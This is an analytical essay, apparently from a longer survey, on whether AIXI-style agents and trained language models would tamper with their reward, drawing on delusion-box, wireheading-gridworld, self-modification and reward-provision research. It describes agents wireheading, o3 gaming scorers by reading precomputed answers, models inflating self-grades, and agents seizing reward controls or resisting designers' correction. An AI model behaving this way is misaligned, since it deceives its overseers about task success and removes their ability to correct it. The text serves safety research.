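That verdict also depends on what the box can produce. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Bill Hibbard says the agent may prefer real observations if the box cannot generate random ones and the agent cannot predict the environment. An experiment in *AIXIjs* suggests why the first condition matters. Aslanides put a tile that emitted random observations next to the agents' starting position. Two knowledge-seeking designs that value improbable observations stayed at the tile and stopped exploring. A third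 design, which values only changes in its own beliefs, explored normally. The tile is not a delusion box, but a box that could generate noise would attract the first two designs in the same way.

Ring and Orseau also argue that a reward-seeking agent with modifiable code can end up behaving like an agent whose only goal is survival. Their more basic claim is that a reward-seeking agent will use the delusion box at all. This is the claim to test on AIXI's approximations, since they also seek reward.

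### How sure the reward-seeker has to be

Let $\bar r$ be the average reward per cycle that the agent expects if it leaves an existing box alone. All values here are averages per cycle, between 0 and 1.

If the agent tries to use the box, it gets 1 per cycle when the box exists. Ring and Orseau assume the worst for the case where there is no box, so the plan is worth at least $P$. If the agent does not try, it gets $\bar r$ when the box exists. For the case where there is no box, they assume the best possible outcome, a reward of 1. The honest plan is then worth at most

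$$P\bar r + (1-P) = 1 - P(1-\bar r)$$

The box is certain to be the better plan when $P > 1 - P(1-\bar r)$, which rearranges to

$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

An agent that averages 0.5 without the box will use it by the time its belief passes 0.67. An agent that averages 0.9 has more to lose if it is wrong, so its threshold is 0.91.

Both assumptions make the box less attractive, so an agent may well start using it at a lower level of belief. If honest work also yields $\bar r$ in worlds without a box, the threshold drops to $\bar r$, which is 0.5 instead of 0.67 in the first case. If a failed attempt also loses no reward, any belief above zero is enough.

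For the argument to apply, the agent's hypothesis class has to include environments with a box, its experience has to raise $P$ far enough, and its planner has to recognise the better plan. A universal prior is not necessary. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, notes that Ring and Orseau's reasoning holds for any way of assigning probabilities to histories, though he does not regard it as a complete proof. He adds that it still applies if the agent replaces its mixture with the single most probable model of its environment. (His own proposal is to define utility on such a model instead of on observations.)

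### Adding planning errors

Ring and Orseau assume exact planning. Their argument can be extended to an inexact planner with some arithmetic that is not in their paper. Suppose that the planner's estimate of each plan's value can be wrong by up to $d$ in either direction. In the worst case it underrates the box by $d$ and overrates honest work by $d$, so it is certain to choose the box only if

$$P - d > 1 - P(1-\bar r) + d, \quad\text{or}\quad P > \frac{1+2d}{2-\bar r}$$

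A probability cannot exceed 1, so once $d$ reaches $(1-\bar r)/2$, no belief is strong enough to guarantee that the agent will use the box.

| Average reward without the box | Threshold with exact planning | Threshold with $d = 0.02$ | Threshold with $d = 0.1$ | Error at which the guarantee is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.95 | none | 0.05 |
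| 0.99 | 0.99 | none | none | 0.005 |

The result is therefore robust only for an agent that does badly at its task. An agent that does well may still use the box, because an error can just as easily make it overestimate the box's value as underestimate it.

The formula compares using the box throughout with never using it, but an agent that chooses one action at a time can also wait. If it is sure that the box exists and plans $m$ cycles ahead, waiting one cycle lowers its average reward by $(1-\bar r)/m$. With $\bar r = 0.5$ and $m = 100$, the loss is 0.005, so an error of 0.0025 in each estimate can cancel it. A planner with a consistent bias could therefore put off using the box in every cycle, even though it rates using the box far above never using it. Random errors would matter less, since they would eventually favour using the box.

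The same reasoning covers Leike and Hutter's limit-computable agent, whose actions are always within ε of the best available value. If the agent is certain that the box exists and ε is smaller than $(1-\bar r)/m$, it cannot put off using the box even once. The construction works for any positive ε, so Ring and Orseau's statement holds for this agent if ε is small enough. AIXItl and MC-AIXI have no guarantee that their actions are within ε of the best available value.

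### Would AIXItl use the box?

AIXItl can represent the box because it judges its candidate programs by AIXI's own value function. It follows the candidate that claims the highest value, and no candidate may claim more than its true value. The question is therefore how much of the box's value a candidate can justify within its time limit. Hutter defined AIXItl years before Ring and Orseau described the delusion box, but his definitions partly answer it.

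The policy itself is short, since it only has to keep telling the box to report a reward of 1. To justify a rating for this policy, a candidate can run environment programs that contain a box, check that they reproduce the history so far, and add up their weights. It will not find all of them in $t$ steps, so its rating will be lower than the true value, but honest candidates cannot overstate their value either. If $P = 0.9$ and $\bar r = 0.5$, an honest candidate's rating can be at most $1 - 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.55$, while the box is worth at least 0.9. A candidate that uses the box is therefore certain to win if it can justify about 61% of the box's guaranteed value. If $P = 0.95$ and $\bar r = 0.9$, it has to justify about 95%.

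AIXItl can tolerate a larger error than a planner whose ratings can be too high or too low, because its ratings can only be too low. If its rating of the candidate that uses the box is too low by at most $d$, the threshold is $(1+d)/(2-\bar r)$, and the guarantee holds as long as $d$ is below $1-\bar r$, twice the earlier limit.

Limited computing time may even favour the box. To justify a high rating, a candidate that plays chess honestly has to find environments that fit the history and show that its moves will beat the opponents it might face. A candidate that uses the box also has to find such environments, but then it only has to show that the box exists and will output what its program specifies. AIXItl could then choose the box because its value is easier to prove, even if honest play would earn nearly as much.

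The requirement for proof does not rule out the box either. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a design for a program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is an improvement, and Ring and Orseau remark that it too would use the box. AIXItl could fail to use the box if the world is so complicated that no candidate can reproduce the history with a box-containing program in $t$ steps, or if a limit on proof length excludes the candidates that can. AIXItl runs too slowly to test this in an experiment of any useful size.

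### Can a context-tree agent learn about the box?

None of MC-AIXI-CTW's test games let the agent tamper with its reward, so the agent's design is the only basis for predicting whether it would. The prediction depends largely on whether the tampering is temporary or permanent.

In Ring and Orseau's model the agent sends the box a new program in every cycle. Suppose one of the agent's available actions makes the box report the maximum reward for that cycle only. The agent's latest action is among the most recent bits in its history, so even a small tree can represent the effect. If the reward is a single bit, one use of the box raises the leaf's estimated probability of another 1 from 0.5 to 0.75, and five uses raise it to 0.92. If the agent relied on this leaf alone, it should use the box again after one trial if it averages 0.5 without the box, and after five if it averages 0.9. The full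 mixture will usually take longer, because it also gives weight to trees that ignore the action. The search finds the box easily in this case, because with enough samples it tries each available action at least once.

A tree can represent the effect of permanent tampering even though the act of tampering soon drops out of the agent's context. Every later reward is at the maximum, so the tree only needs to represent the rule that a long run of maximum rewards will continue.

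The larger problem is how the agent could learn about permanent tampering in advance. A context-tree agent learns what an action does by counting what has followed it, so it has no relevant counts until it first uses the box, and by then it has no decision left to make. Random exploration could lead it to use the box and permanently corrupt its reward signal, but this would be an accident, not the deliberate choice that Ring and Orseau describe. The agent could make that choice if its designers had added an environment with a box to its mixture, or if the game restarted from time to time with the reward signal repaired.

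MC-AIXI-CTW also planned only two to twelve cycles ahead in its tests, so it would not deliberately walk to a box 20 steps away even if its model described the box perfectly.

A longer horizon is not always enough. In *AIXIjs*, Aslanides tested an agent that knew its environment exactly and had two actions. One gave a reward of 4 immediately. The other gave a reward of 1,000, an average of roughly 170 per cycle, but only if the agent kept choosing it for several cycles. With a horizon of less than six, the agent took the small reward. With a long enough horizon, the result depended on the constant $C$, which controls how often the search tries neglected actions. The agent missed the large reward when $C$ was 0.01, collected it reliably when $C$ was from 0.05 to 0.5, and collected it only some of the time when $C$ was 1 or more.

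This test involved no tampering, but a distant delusion box would present the same planning problem. The test also had a large $d$. On a scale where the better plan is worth 1, the worse one is worth about 0.02, so the error formula would allow an error of almost 0.49. The planner still failed under some settings. When a search never samples the good plan, its error can be almost as large as the plan's value.

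### A tile worth ten quadrillion

Aslanides also built a demonstration of wireheading by adding a blue tile to one of his gridworlds. An agent that steps on the tile changes its own sensors, and every later percept then carries a reward of about $10^{16}$, the largest whole number that JavaScript can handle safely. The ordinary dispenser gives a reward of 100.

The MC-AIXI agent first looked for the dispenser. It could plan six steps ahead, and when its search brought it within six steps of the blue tile, it stopped searching and went straight to the tile. Every action then gave it the same enormous reward, so it had no reason to do anything useful.

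The demonstration confirms that a computable agent with an ordinary reward-maximising planner will tamper with its reward when it knows how and the opportunity is close enough. It is a weak test of the rest of Ring and Orseau's argument because the agent did not have to discover the box. Its direct route to the tile only makes sense if its model already included the tile's effect. *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019), a later account of the same simulator, says that the agent initially knows the position of every cell except the dispenser's. $P$ was therefore close to 1 from the start.

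The size of the reward made the test even easier. An agent that believed the tile had only a one-in-a-trillion chance of working would still expect 10,000 per cycle from it, a hundred times the dispenser's reward. Planning errors hardly matter either, because Aslanides typically used 600 samples per move, and a single sample that reached the tile would add more than $10^{13}$ to the average for that plan.

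Such a reward can also distort the search, which divides values by the range of possible rewards before adding a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. If the range includes $10^{16}$, the dispenser's reward of 100 becomes too small to guide the search. If the range covers only ordinary rewards, a single simulated visit to the tile outweighs any bonus, and the search stops trying other actions. Aslanides describes both kinds of distortion for a knowledge-seeking agent whose utility has no upper limit.

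A tile that gave a reward of 100 in every cycle would be a more demanding test. The dispenser dispenses it only three times in four, so an agent standing on it averages about 75, or $\bar r = 0.75$, ignoring small movement penalties. The agent would then need a belief of up to 0.8 in the tile, and a planning error of 0.125 would be enough to remove the guarantee.

Aslanides averaged most of his experiments over 50 runs. For the wireheading demonstration, he showed one picture from before the agent reaches the tile and one from after, but reported no run count or success rate. His software includes a function for repeating a simulation and saving the results, so he could easily have counted the successes.

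### Four ways to tamper

Majha and colleagues extended the demonstration. They drew diagrams of how an agent's actions can affect its reward and looked for points where tampering would pay. They then built tiles for four of these points, the first being Aslanides's original:

| What the tile changes | Effect |
|---|---|
| The reward signal | Every reward becomes about $10^{16}$ |
| The reward function | Every state of the world counts as worth the maximum |
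| The observation signal | The agent appears to be surrounded by gold, the most rewarding sight, wherever it goes |
| The observation function | Every tile looks as though it contains gold |

An agent gains from tampering with its observations only if its reward depends on them. When the environment sets the reward directly, a false picture of gold does not increase the reward, and Majha and colleagues use their diagrams to predict that the agent will not create one. But they argue that real-world rewards always depend on some observation, which gives the agent a reason to falsify that observation. Like Ring and Orseau's goal-seeker, an agent that does so is cut off from the world it was supposed to act on.

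The simulated agents used all four kinds of tile, on grids from 7 × 7 to 20 × 20. Majha and colleagues report that the agents did not always identify the opportunity, because their computing power was limited, but took it consistently once the planning horizon was "high enough". The paper does not give the horizons, the number of runs or how often the agents missed the tile.

All four tiles lead to the maximum reward, so the predicted behaviour is the same for each. A useful control would have been a tile that falsified observations without affecting the reward. If the agent had ignored that tile, the result would have supported the diagrams' more specific prediction and shown that the agent was responding to the incentive.

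The agent probably missed these opportunities because it looks only six steps ahead, while opposite corners of a 20 × 20 grid are at least 38 moves apart. It will notice the tile only if its search for the dispenser takes it nearby, and if it finds the dispenser first, it may stay there for good. A longer horizon makes a miss less likely.

It is less clear how much a longer horizon helps in general. Aslanides found that changing the horizon made little difference to how well his agents did on the ordinary gridworld, because planning further ahead accurately takes exponentially more samples. With five actions, there are 15,625 sequences of six moves and about 244 million of twelve. The size of the reward could explain why the two findings differ. A planner needs reasonably accurate estimates to find a dispenser that gives a reward of 100, but a tile that gives $10^{16}$ only has to turn up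 in one sample. With a longer horizon, Majha and colleagues' agents may therefore have tampered more reliably than they would have for a modest gain.

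## Taking control of how reward is provided

Ring and Orseau assume that the agent already thinks a delusion box is likely to exist. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) explains how an agent could form such a belief through ordinary experience. Its argument starts from six assumptions about advanced agents instead of from AIXI's formula, so it could apply to any capable learner that infers its goal from a signal.

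### The display and the camera

In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter illustrate the argument with a hypothetical machine that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the display and passes the number to the agent as its reward. The agent can explain its past rewards as matching either the number on the display or the number the camera saw. The two numbers have always been the same, so the agent can't tell from its data which explanation is right. The explanations predict different rewards only if the agent holds a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera.

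The agent therefore has a reason to try it. There is little doubt about the outcome, because the reward is whatever the camera reads. If a reward of 1 arrives while the display shows 0.6, the agent can rule out the idea that the number on the display determines its reward. Cohen and colleagues conclude that no observation can refute the idea that people wanted the reward itself to be sent.

Taking the paper away doesn't help. The reward falls because the camera sees the display again, as the camera explanation predicts. The agent has only learnt that people can interrupt its reward, which gives it a reason to stop them. Some chance of an interruption always remains, so the agent always has a use for more resources. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes how a sufficiently advanced agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy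 and leave none for growing food.

### How much belief justifies a test

Some simple arithmetic, which is not from the paper, gives an idea of how seriously the agent has to take the camera explanation. Let $p$ be its probability for that explanation, $\bar r$ its average reward per cycle without tampering, and $m$ the number of cycles it plans for. Suppose that the test costs $c$ if the explanation is wrong, and that the paper secures a reward of 1 in every cycle if it is right. The test is worthwhile when

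$$p\,m\,(1-\bar r) > (1-p)\,c$$

Take an agent that already averages 0.9 and would lose a whole cycle's reward, 0.9, if the test failed.

| Cycles planned for | Probability above which the test pays |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.69 |
| 12 | 0.43 |
| 1,000 | 0.009 |

Ring and Orseau's threshold for the same average reward was 0.91. It is much higher because they compare always using the box with never using it, whereas this agent can remove the paper after one cycle.

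For AIXI, the probabilities depend on program length. If the camera explanation needs a program $n$ bits longer than the display explanation, its odds are about $2^{-n}$ to 1. AIXI would still run the test with a difference of six bits if it had 1,000 cycles to go, or 16 bits if it had a million. A long horizon can therefore make up for a moderate bias against the camera explanation, but not for a bias of hundreds of bits.

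### The six assumptions

In paraphrase, Cohen and colleagues assume that:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its unknown environment at least as well as a human does.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning and probably acts rationally on that understanding.
3. It probably has no strong built-in bias towards the goal its designers intended and against the goal of controlling the signal.
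4. Testing the difference costs little according to either hypothesis.
5. If no theoretical argument could rule out an achievement, an agent with a rich enough set of actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one in a game that it is possible to win.

The first four items on the list are about whether the agent would come to want control of the reward signal, and the last two are about whether it could take that control and keep it when people resist. No published work checks the list against AIXI's approximations, so the entries below are inferences from how the agents work.

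| Assumption | AIXI | AIXItl | MC-AIXI-CTW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Good hypotheses | Holds | Holds for its value function, but the candidate programs may lack the time to use them | Fails: it has only context trees over the last 32 to 96 bits |
| 2. Rational about learning | Holds | Holds as far as a candidate can justify the gain | Holds only within 2 to 12 cycles |
| 3. No strong bias | Depends on the universal computer | Depends on the universal computer | Does not apply: it has no hypotheses about displays or cameras |
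| 4. Cheap test | Depends on the world | Depends on the world | Often fails, because a short horizon leaves little time to recover the cost |
| 5. Tampering is possible | Depends on the world and the available actions | Depends on the world and the available actions | Fails in all nine of its test games |
| 6. Beats weaker agents | Plausible if its beliefs are accurate | Unknown for any practical limits | No evidence beyond small games |

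The argument carries over to AIXItl if its time and length limits are generous enough, but not to MC-AIXI-CTW. A context-tree agent could discover the trick with the paper only by accident, as with the delusion box. Its short horizon also makes it myopic, which is one of the remedies that Cohen and colleagues discuss. But a programmer can lengthen the horizon or widen the hypothesis class.

An MC-AIXI agent with hand-written hypotheses could in principle satisfy the first four assumptions, but in the wireheading demonstrations the agent already knew what the blue tile did. A better test would be to give the agent two hypotheses, one in which the tile works and one in which it doesn't, and see whether it goes to the tile to learn which is true. No published experiment does this.

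### An agent that predicts itself

AIXI and MC-AIXI choose actions by searching through possible futures. In 2023 Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, proposed Self-AIXI, which replaces nearly all of this search with learning. Self-AIXI has AIXI's mixture over environments, $\xi$, and a second mixture, $\zeta$, over policies. It uses $\zeta$ to predict its own actions, updating it by Bayes' rule each time it acts. It then chooses

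$$a_t = \arg\max_a Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$$

where $Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$ is the reward it expects if it takes action $a$ now and afterwards behaves as $\zeta$ predicts. The agent improves on its predicted behaviour by one step. The improved action becomes part of the history, $\zeta$ learns to expect it, and the next improvement starts from there.

Self-AIXI's reliance on a self-model can lead to an error that AIXI's planning cannot make. Suppose a switch in the next room fixes the reward at 1, ordinary work yields 0.5, and going next door lowers long-run average reward by 0.02. AIXI assumes it will act optimally once it arrives, so it values the trip at 0.98 and goes. Self-AIXI instead uses its self-model to predict what it would do there. If the self-model gives a 10% chance of pressing the switch, the trip is worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.02 = 0.53, so the agent goes. On arrival it compares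 the actions directly and presses the switch. If the self-model gives only a 1% chance, the trip is worth 0.485 and the agent stays where it is. It would have pressed the switch if it had gone, but because it stays, it never gets the evidence that would correct its self-model.

Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected performance converges to AIXI's, but their proof needs an assumption that excludes such cases. Roughly, the agent's shortfall from optimal play must not be much larger after actions it would not take than after actions it does take. With a discount factor of 0.99, it can be only about 1% larger. Catt and colleagues conjectured that the assumption holds except in some exotic classes of environments. Meulemans and colleagues have since shown that Self-AIXI does not always converge to AIXI. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known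 Games* (2025) also identifies gaps in the convergence result.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, repair Self-AIXI by adding random exploration, so that in each cycle it picks an action at random with a small probability $\tau$. If there are $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions, each then has a probability of at least $\tau/|\mathcal{A}|$, and every sequence of $L$ actions has a probability of at least $(\tau/|\mathcal{A}|)^L$. An agent whose predictions about its own behaviour become accurate can no longer stay badly wrong about any short sequence, because it might carry that sequence out. In the example, the agent eventually goes next door, presses the switch and learns that it does so. Kim and Lee prove that the repaired agent comes within ε of optimal performance in the long run, where the achievable ε depends on how often it explores.

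Catt and colleagues built an approximation of Self-AIXI using context trees and Monte Carlo search. It outperformed a comparable AIXI approximation in three environments and matched it in two. They compared only task performance and did not test whether the agents would tamper with their reward.

### An agent that predicts only its returns

Kim and Lee's main proposal is AIQI, short for Universal AI with Q-Induction. It is model-free, so it doesn't model its environment and predicts only its own return, the discounted sum of its rewards over the next $H$ cycles. Its hypotheses are rules for predicting the return from the history and the next action, and it combines them in a Bayesian mixture. In each cycle it takes the action with the highest predicted return, except that it occasionally acts at random.

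The agent learns an action's true return only after $H$ cycles, so it cannot yet label its latest actions with their returns. AIQI avoids this problem by labelling only every $N$th cycle, where $N$ is at least $H$. It keeps $N$ separate predictors, one for each possible starting point, and uses whichever has a complete set of labels.

AIQI's hypotheses must include the correct rule for predicting its own returns, a condition called a "grain of truth". This is awkward because its returns depend on its actions, which depend on its predictions. Kim and Lee meet the condition with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult the device. Given that condition, they prove that AIQI is strongly asymptotically ε-optimal, meaning that in every environment in its class, with probability one, its expected reward from some point on stays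 within ε of the best achievable.

The theorem requires demanding settings. With a discount factor of 0.99 and ε = 0.05, AIQI must predict returns over 986 cycles, distinguish 20,000 levels of return and act at random in at most one cycle in 20,000.

AIQI-CTW, the version that Kim and Lee ran, looks ahead 2 to 12 cycles, distinguishes 9 to 13 levels and explores at least 1% of the time. They tested it eight times each on biased rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4 × 4 grid. Given the same running time, it outperformed MC-AIXI-CTW in all three games because it spends no time on search. Its advantage was partly due to the limited computation allowed. In the grid game, for example, Kim and Lee gave MC-AIXI-CTW 40 samples per move, whereas Veness and colleagues had used 500. Kim and Lee acknowledge that MC-AIXI-CTW can play optimally with far more computation.

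### Tampering in the long run

Kim and Lee do not discuss reward tampering, but their theorem implies that AIQI would eventually tamper with its reward in some environments. Suppose a switch 20 moves away permanently fixes the reward at 1, the agent earns nothing on the way, and ordinary work yields 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.99, going to the switch is worth $0.99^{20}$, or about 0.82. An agent that kept working forever would be 0.32 short of the best achievable value in every cycle. The theorem allows a shortfall of only 0.05, so AIQI must eventually head for the switch, provided the environment is in its class and the switch remains available. The repaired Self-AIXI must do the same if its ε is small enough.

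AIQI has no hypotheses about where its reward comes from, so it does not meet Cohen and colleagues' first assumption. It still tampers with its reward, without representing the difference between a display and a camera. Kim and Lee hope that AIQI will help clarify which parts of an agent matter for safety. An explicit world model does not seem to be necessary for reward tampering.

AIXI has no comparable guarantee. Kim and Lee cite a proof that no deterministic policy, including AIXI's, can be strongly asymptotically ε-optimal for any ε below 1/4. If AIXI's prior undervalues the switch, AIXI may never try it, whereas AIQI's random exploration eventually corrects such a mistake.

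However, "eventually" can be an extremely long time. With five actions and the exploration rate above, the probability of making 20 particular moves purely by random exploration is $10^{-100}$. AIQI might find the switch much sooner if one of its simpler prediction rules extrapolated correctly, but the theorem doesn't limit how long this can take. The result also doesn't extend to AIQI-CTW, whose settings are far from meeting the theorem's conditions and whose context trees may not contain the correct rule.

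Learning from someone else's behaviour removes the guarantee. Kim and Lee prove this with a game in which choosing action 1 in every cycle earns a reward of 1, starting with action 1 and then deviating earns nothing, and starting with any other action earns just under a third. AIQI learns from a demonstrator who, after starting with action 1, follows through less than one time in six. From this behaviour it learns that starting with action 1 usually turns out badly, so it avoids the best strategy. If the best strategy were to tamper with the reward signal, AIQI could avoid tampering for the same reason.

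### Turner's objection

MC-AIXI, Self-AIXI and AIQI are explicitly programmed to choose the action with the highest predicted reward, unlike most neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that this difference undermines conclusions drawn from AIXI.

A standard training method, the policy gradient, shows what he means. After the network takes action $a$ in situation $h$ and receives a return $R$, the training algorithm adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$:

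$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,(R-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid h)$$

Here $\alpha$ scales the adjustment and $b$ is a baseline, such as the average return. If the return is above the baseline, the action becomes more likely. Reward determines the size and direction of the adjustment, but it need not be an input to the network, and the formula does not make the network predict or want reward.

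Turner describes a robot whose trainer presses a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computations led to that action, and these are probably about rubbish and bins. If the robot later works out that it could press the button itself, it will judge this plan by the goals it already has, and pressing the button puts no rubbish in the bin. It may even avoid the button because pressing it would change those goals, much as a person might avoid heroin precisely because they expect to enjoy it. If the robot had pressed the button often during training, the presses would have reinforced button-pressing. Turner's argument allows for this, because he denies only that training on reward makes reward the goal by default.

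The objection does not affect MC-AIXI or AIXItl, which are programmed to maximize reward. But it does invalidate the inference from "AIXI would seize its reward signal" to "a capable network trained on reward would do so too", because that inference assumes the network has the goal of maximizing reward, which AIXI has by definition.

Cohen replies that if an agent has to work out what earns reward and pursue it in order to succeed, it is deliberately optimizing reward, whatever its deeper motive. For example, a network that does well at many unfamiliar video games can't rely on fixed habits. It has to use the rewards it observes to work out what counts as success in each new game, and then pursue that.

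This argument is persuasive for an agent whose idea of success follows observed reward, but less persuasive as a claim about every network that performs well. A player who wants to win fairly and a player who wants the highest number on the screen behave identically until there is a chance to cheat, so training that never includes a successful cheat does not favor either. Cohen and colleagues' agent faces the same ambiguity between the display and the camera and resolves it by testing, but a network whose goal is tied to the display has no reason to run the test.

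Turner's position also leaves open the possibility that an AI would seize the reward signal. In his essay, his collaborator Quintin Pope remarks that an AI would probably want control of the reward button to prevent updates to its values that it would not endorse. Pope calls this power-seeking, not reward-seeking, but the distinction may matter little to the trainer, who would lose control of the button in both cases.

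### Evidence from language models

Several experiments provide evidence about whether trained language models pursue their scores. These models do not plan against an explicit mixture of environments, so they are not approximations of AIXI, and their behaviour can neither confirm nor refute a theorem about it. Meulemans and colleagues think language models resemble their self-predicting agents, because both can predict actions and observations. But they note that current training typically uses the predictive model only as a starting point for the policy.

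METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, studied OpenAI's model o3 in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025). METR gave o3 automatically scored programming and research tasks, then looked for runs where it raised its score by exploiting the scoring system. It found this in 39 of 128 runs (30%) on a set of machine-learning research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7%) on a broader set of software tasks. In one run, o3 was asked to make a program faster but instead searched the computer's memory for the answer the scorer had already calculated. METR suggested that the rates differed so much because o3 could often see the scoring code in the research tasks.

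The model clearly pursued high scores by means its users did not intend. But the evaluation score was not the reward used to train it, and the instructions had asked for a high score. Both Turner and Cohen can explain the result, Turner by saying that training had reinforced the habit of exploiting scorers, and Cohen by saying that the model had learnt to look for whatever determines its reward.

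*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* tested two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks. When a model's grade for its own work determined its training reward, it learnt to inflate its grades without a matching improvement in accuracy, especially when summarizing text. Inflation was much lower when the grade did not affect the reward. This grade inflation is a simple form of the delusion box, but it does not require the model to have reward as a goal. A policy-gradient update makes high grades more likely whenever high reward follows them, even if the model does not represent the link between them.

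To tell the two views apart, an experiment would have to offer a trained model a new way to control its reward that is unlike anything training reinforced and does not help with the task.

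## Self-modification: when small planning errors compound

Tampering with a reward signal leaves an agent's program unchanged, but an agent that is part of the world it acts on may also be able to change its program, by editing its source code or damaging the computer that runs it. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that an intelligent system would protect its goals from such changes, because a future version with other goals would do less to achieve the present ones. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) turned this argument into theorems in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. They compared three ways for an agent to value its future and found that the argument holds for only one.

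### Actions that rewrite the agent

In their model every action has two parts:

$$a_t = (\breve a_t,\ \pi_{t+1})$$

The first part, $\breve a_t$, goes to the environment. The second part is the policy that will choose the agent's next action. An agent can stay as it is by picking its current policy again. In another version of the model, the agent instead picks its next utility function, $u_{t+1}$, which its future self plans to maximize. A utility function gives every history a number between 0 and 1. For a reward-seeker such as AIXI, that number is the latest reward. Each step counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, so the total utility is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$.

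Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent can modify itself in any way at any time and knows what each modification does. They also assume that modifications don't directly affect the percepts or the utility, so the agent is never punished just for modifying itself. Few real agents would have this much freedom, but the assumption is useful because a proof that an agent will not misuse unlimited freedom also covers an equally good planner with less of it.

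One example is an agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. A bug in the interface lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Unlike an agent using a delusion box, this agent still receives correct reports of wins and losses, but they no longer affect its utility.

### Three ways to value the future

The three value functions differ in which utility function judges the future and which policy they expect to choose the later actions:

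$$\begin{aligned}
Q^{\text{hedonistic}} &= \mathbb{E}\big[\,u_{t+1} + \gamma V^{\pi}\,\big]\\
Q^{\text{ignorant}} &= \mathbb{E}\big[\,u_{t} + \gamma V^{\pi}\,\big]\\
Q^{\text{realistic}} &= \mathbb{E}\big[\,u_{t} + \gamma V^{\pi_{t+1}}\,\big]
\end{aligned}$$

A hedonistic agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. An ignorant agent uses its current utility function and assumes that its current policy $\pi$ will choose its later actions, even if the agent modifies itself. A realistic agent also uses its current utility function, but it takes into account that the new policy $\pi_{t+1}$ will choose the later actions.

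Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9, so the chess agent can get at most 10. It now averages 0.5 per step, and would average 0.1 at chess if it stopped caring about the result.

| Value function | Value of keeping the goal | Value of switching to "always 1" | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Switches |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Either |
| Realistic | 5 | 1 | Keeps its goal |

Theorem 14 in the paper covers the hedonistic agent. A policy that always sets the utility function to 1 is optimal for this agent because it achieves the maximum value of $1/(1-\gamma)$. Everitt and colleagues warn that such an agent might then care only about surviving to keep receiving a utility of 1, though it might equally not mind being switched off.

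According to Theorem 15, an ignorant agent is indifferent to modifying itself. Its value formula uses $\pi$ for all later actions, and the percepts do not depend on modifications, so $\pi_{t+1}$ does not affect the result. Two plans that do the same things in the world have the same value even if one also damages the agent, so the agent could damage itself by accident.

### Why a perfect planner loses nothing

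The reassuring result is Theorem 16, which shows that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, any policy it later adopts will choose actions that are just as good by the original utility function.

The proof goes one step at a time. Suppose the current policy chooses optimally and could hand over to a successor that would make a mistake after some percept. Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent gives every percept a positive probability, so the mistake lowers the expected value of handing over, even if only slightly. The agent could take the same action in the world but hand over to its original policy, which would not make the mistake. Choosing the flawed successor would therefore be suboptimal, so the current policy would not do it. The successor it does choose must be optimal after every percept it could receive, and the same reasoning applies to that successor's own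 choice of successor.

Hibbard had already proved that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself. This result is weaker because it holds even for ignorant agents. Theorem 16 shows that every optimal policy of a realistic agent makes only harmless changes, however the agent breaks ties. The agent may still rewrite its code to run faster, or adopt a successor that would behave badly in situations it will never reach.

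The premise about percepts holds for some approximations and not for others. A context-tree agent's counting estimates never reach zero, so it considers every percept possible. The gridworld agents in *AIXIjs* can rule percepts out. Once such an agent has found what it takes to be the only dispenser, it assigns zero probability to a payout on any other tile, so it sees no risk in a successor that would behave erratically after such a payout. The payout may still occur if the agent's hypothesis class is wrong.

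Theorem 16 also applies when the utility function is badly specified, and Everitt and colleagues note that a realistic agent will then resist its designers' attempts to correct it. If the utility function is supposed to change as the agent learns what people want, the agent will prefer to freeze the current version. It may also remove any exploration that lowers its expected utility. The theorem does not cover tampering with percepts, so a realistic reward-seeker would keep its goal of maximizing the reward signal but could still use a delusion box to achieve it.

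### The cost of a small planning error

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, kept this model but dropped the assumption that the agent plans perfectly. Their agent is an ε-optimizer: at the start, the value of its policy, including everything its successors will do, is within ε of the best achievable. They then asked how much of the attainable value the agent could be losing by step $t$, counting rewards from that step onwards at full weight. Their answer is that the expected loss is at most

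$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

The proof is short. A loss of $\delta$ at step $t$ counts as $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$ at step 1, and the total loss at step 1 is at most ε, so $\delta$ is at most $\varepsilon/\gamma^{t-1}$. The second term caps the loss at the most an agent can lose.

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the bound doubles about every six and a half steps:

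| Step | Largest possible expected loss, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 23 | 0.10 |
| 45 | 1.0 |
| 67 and later | 10 |

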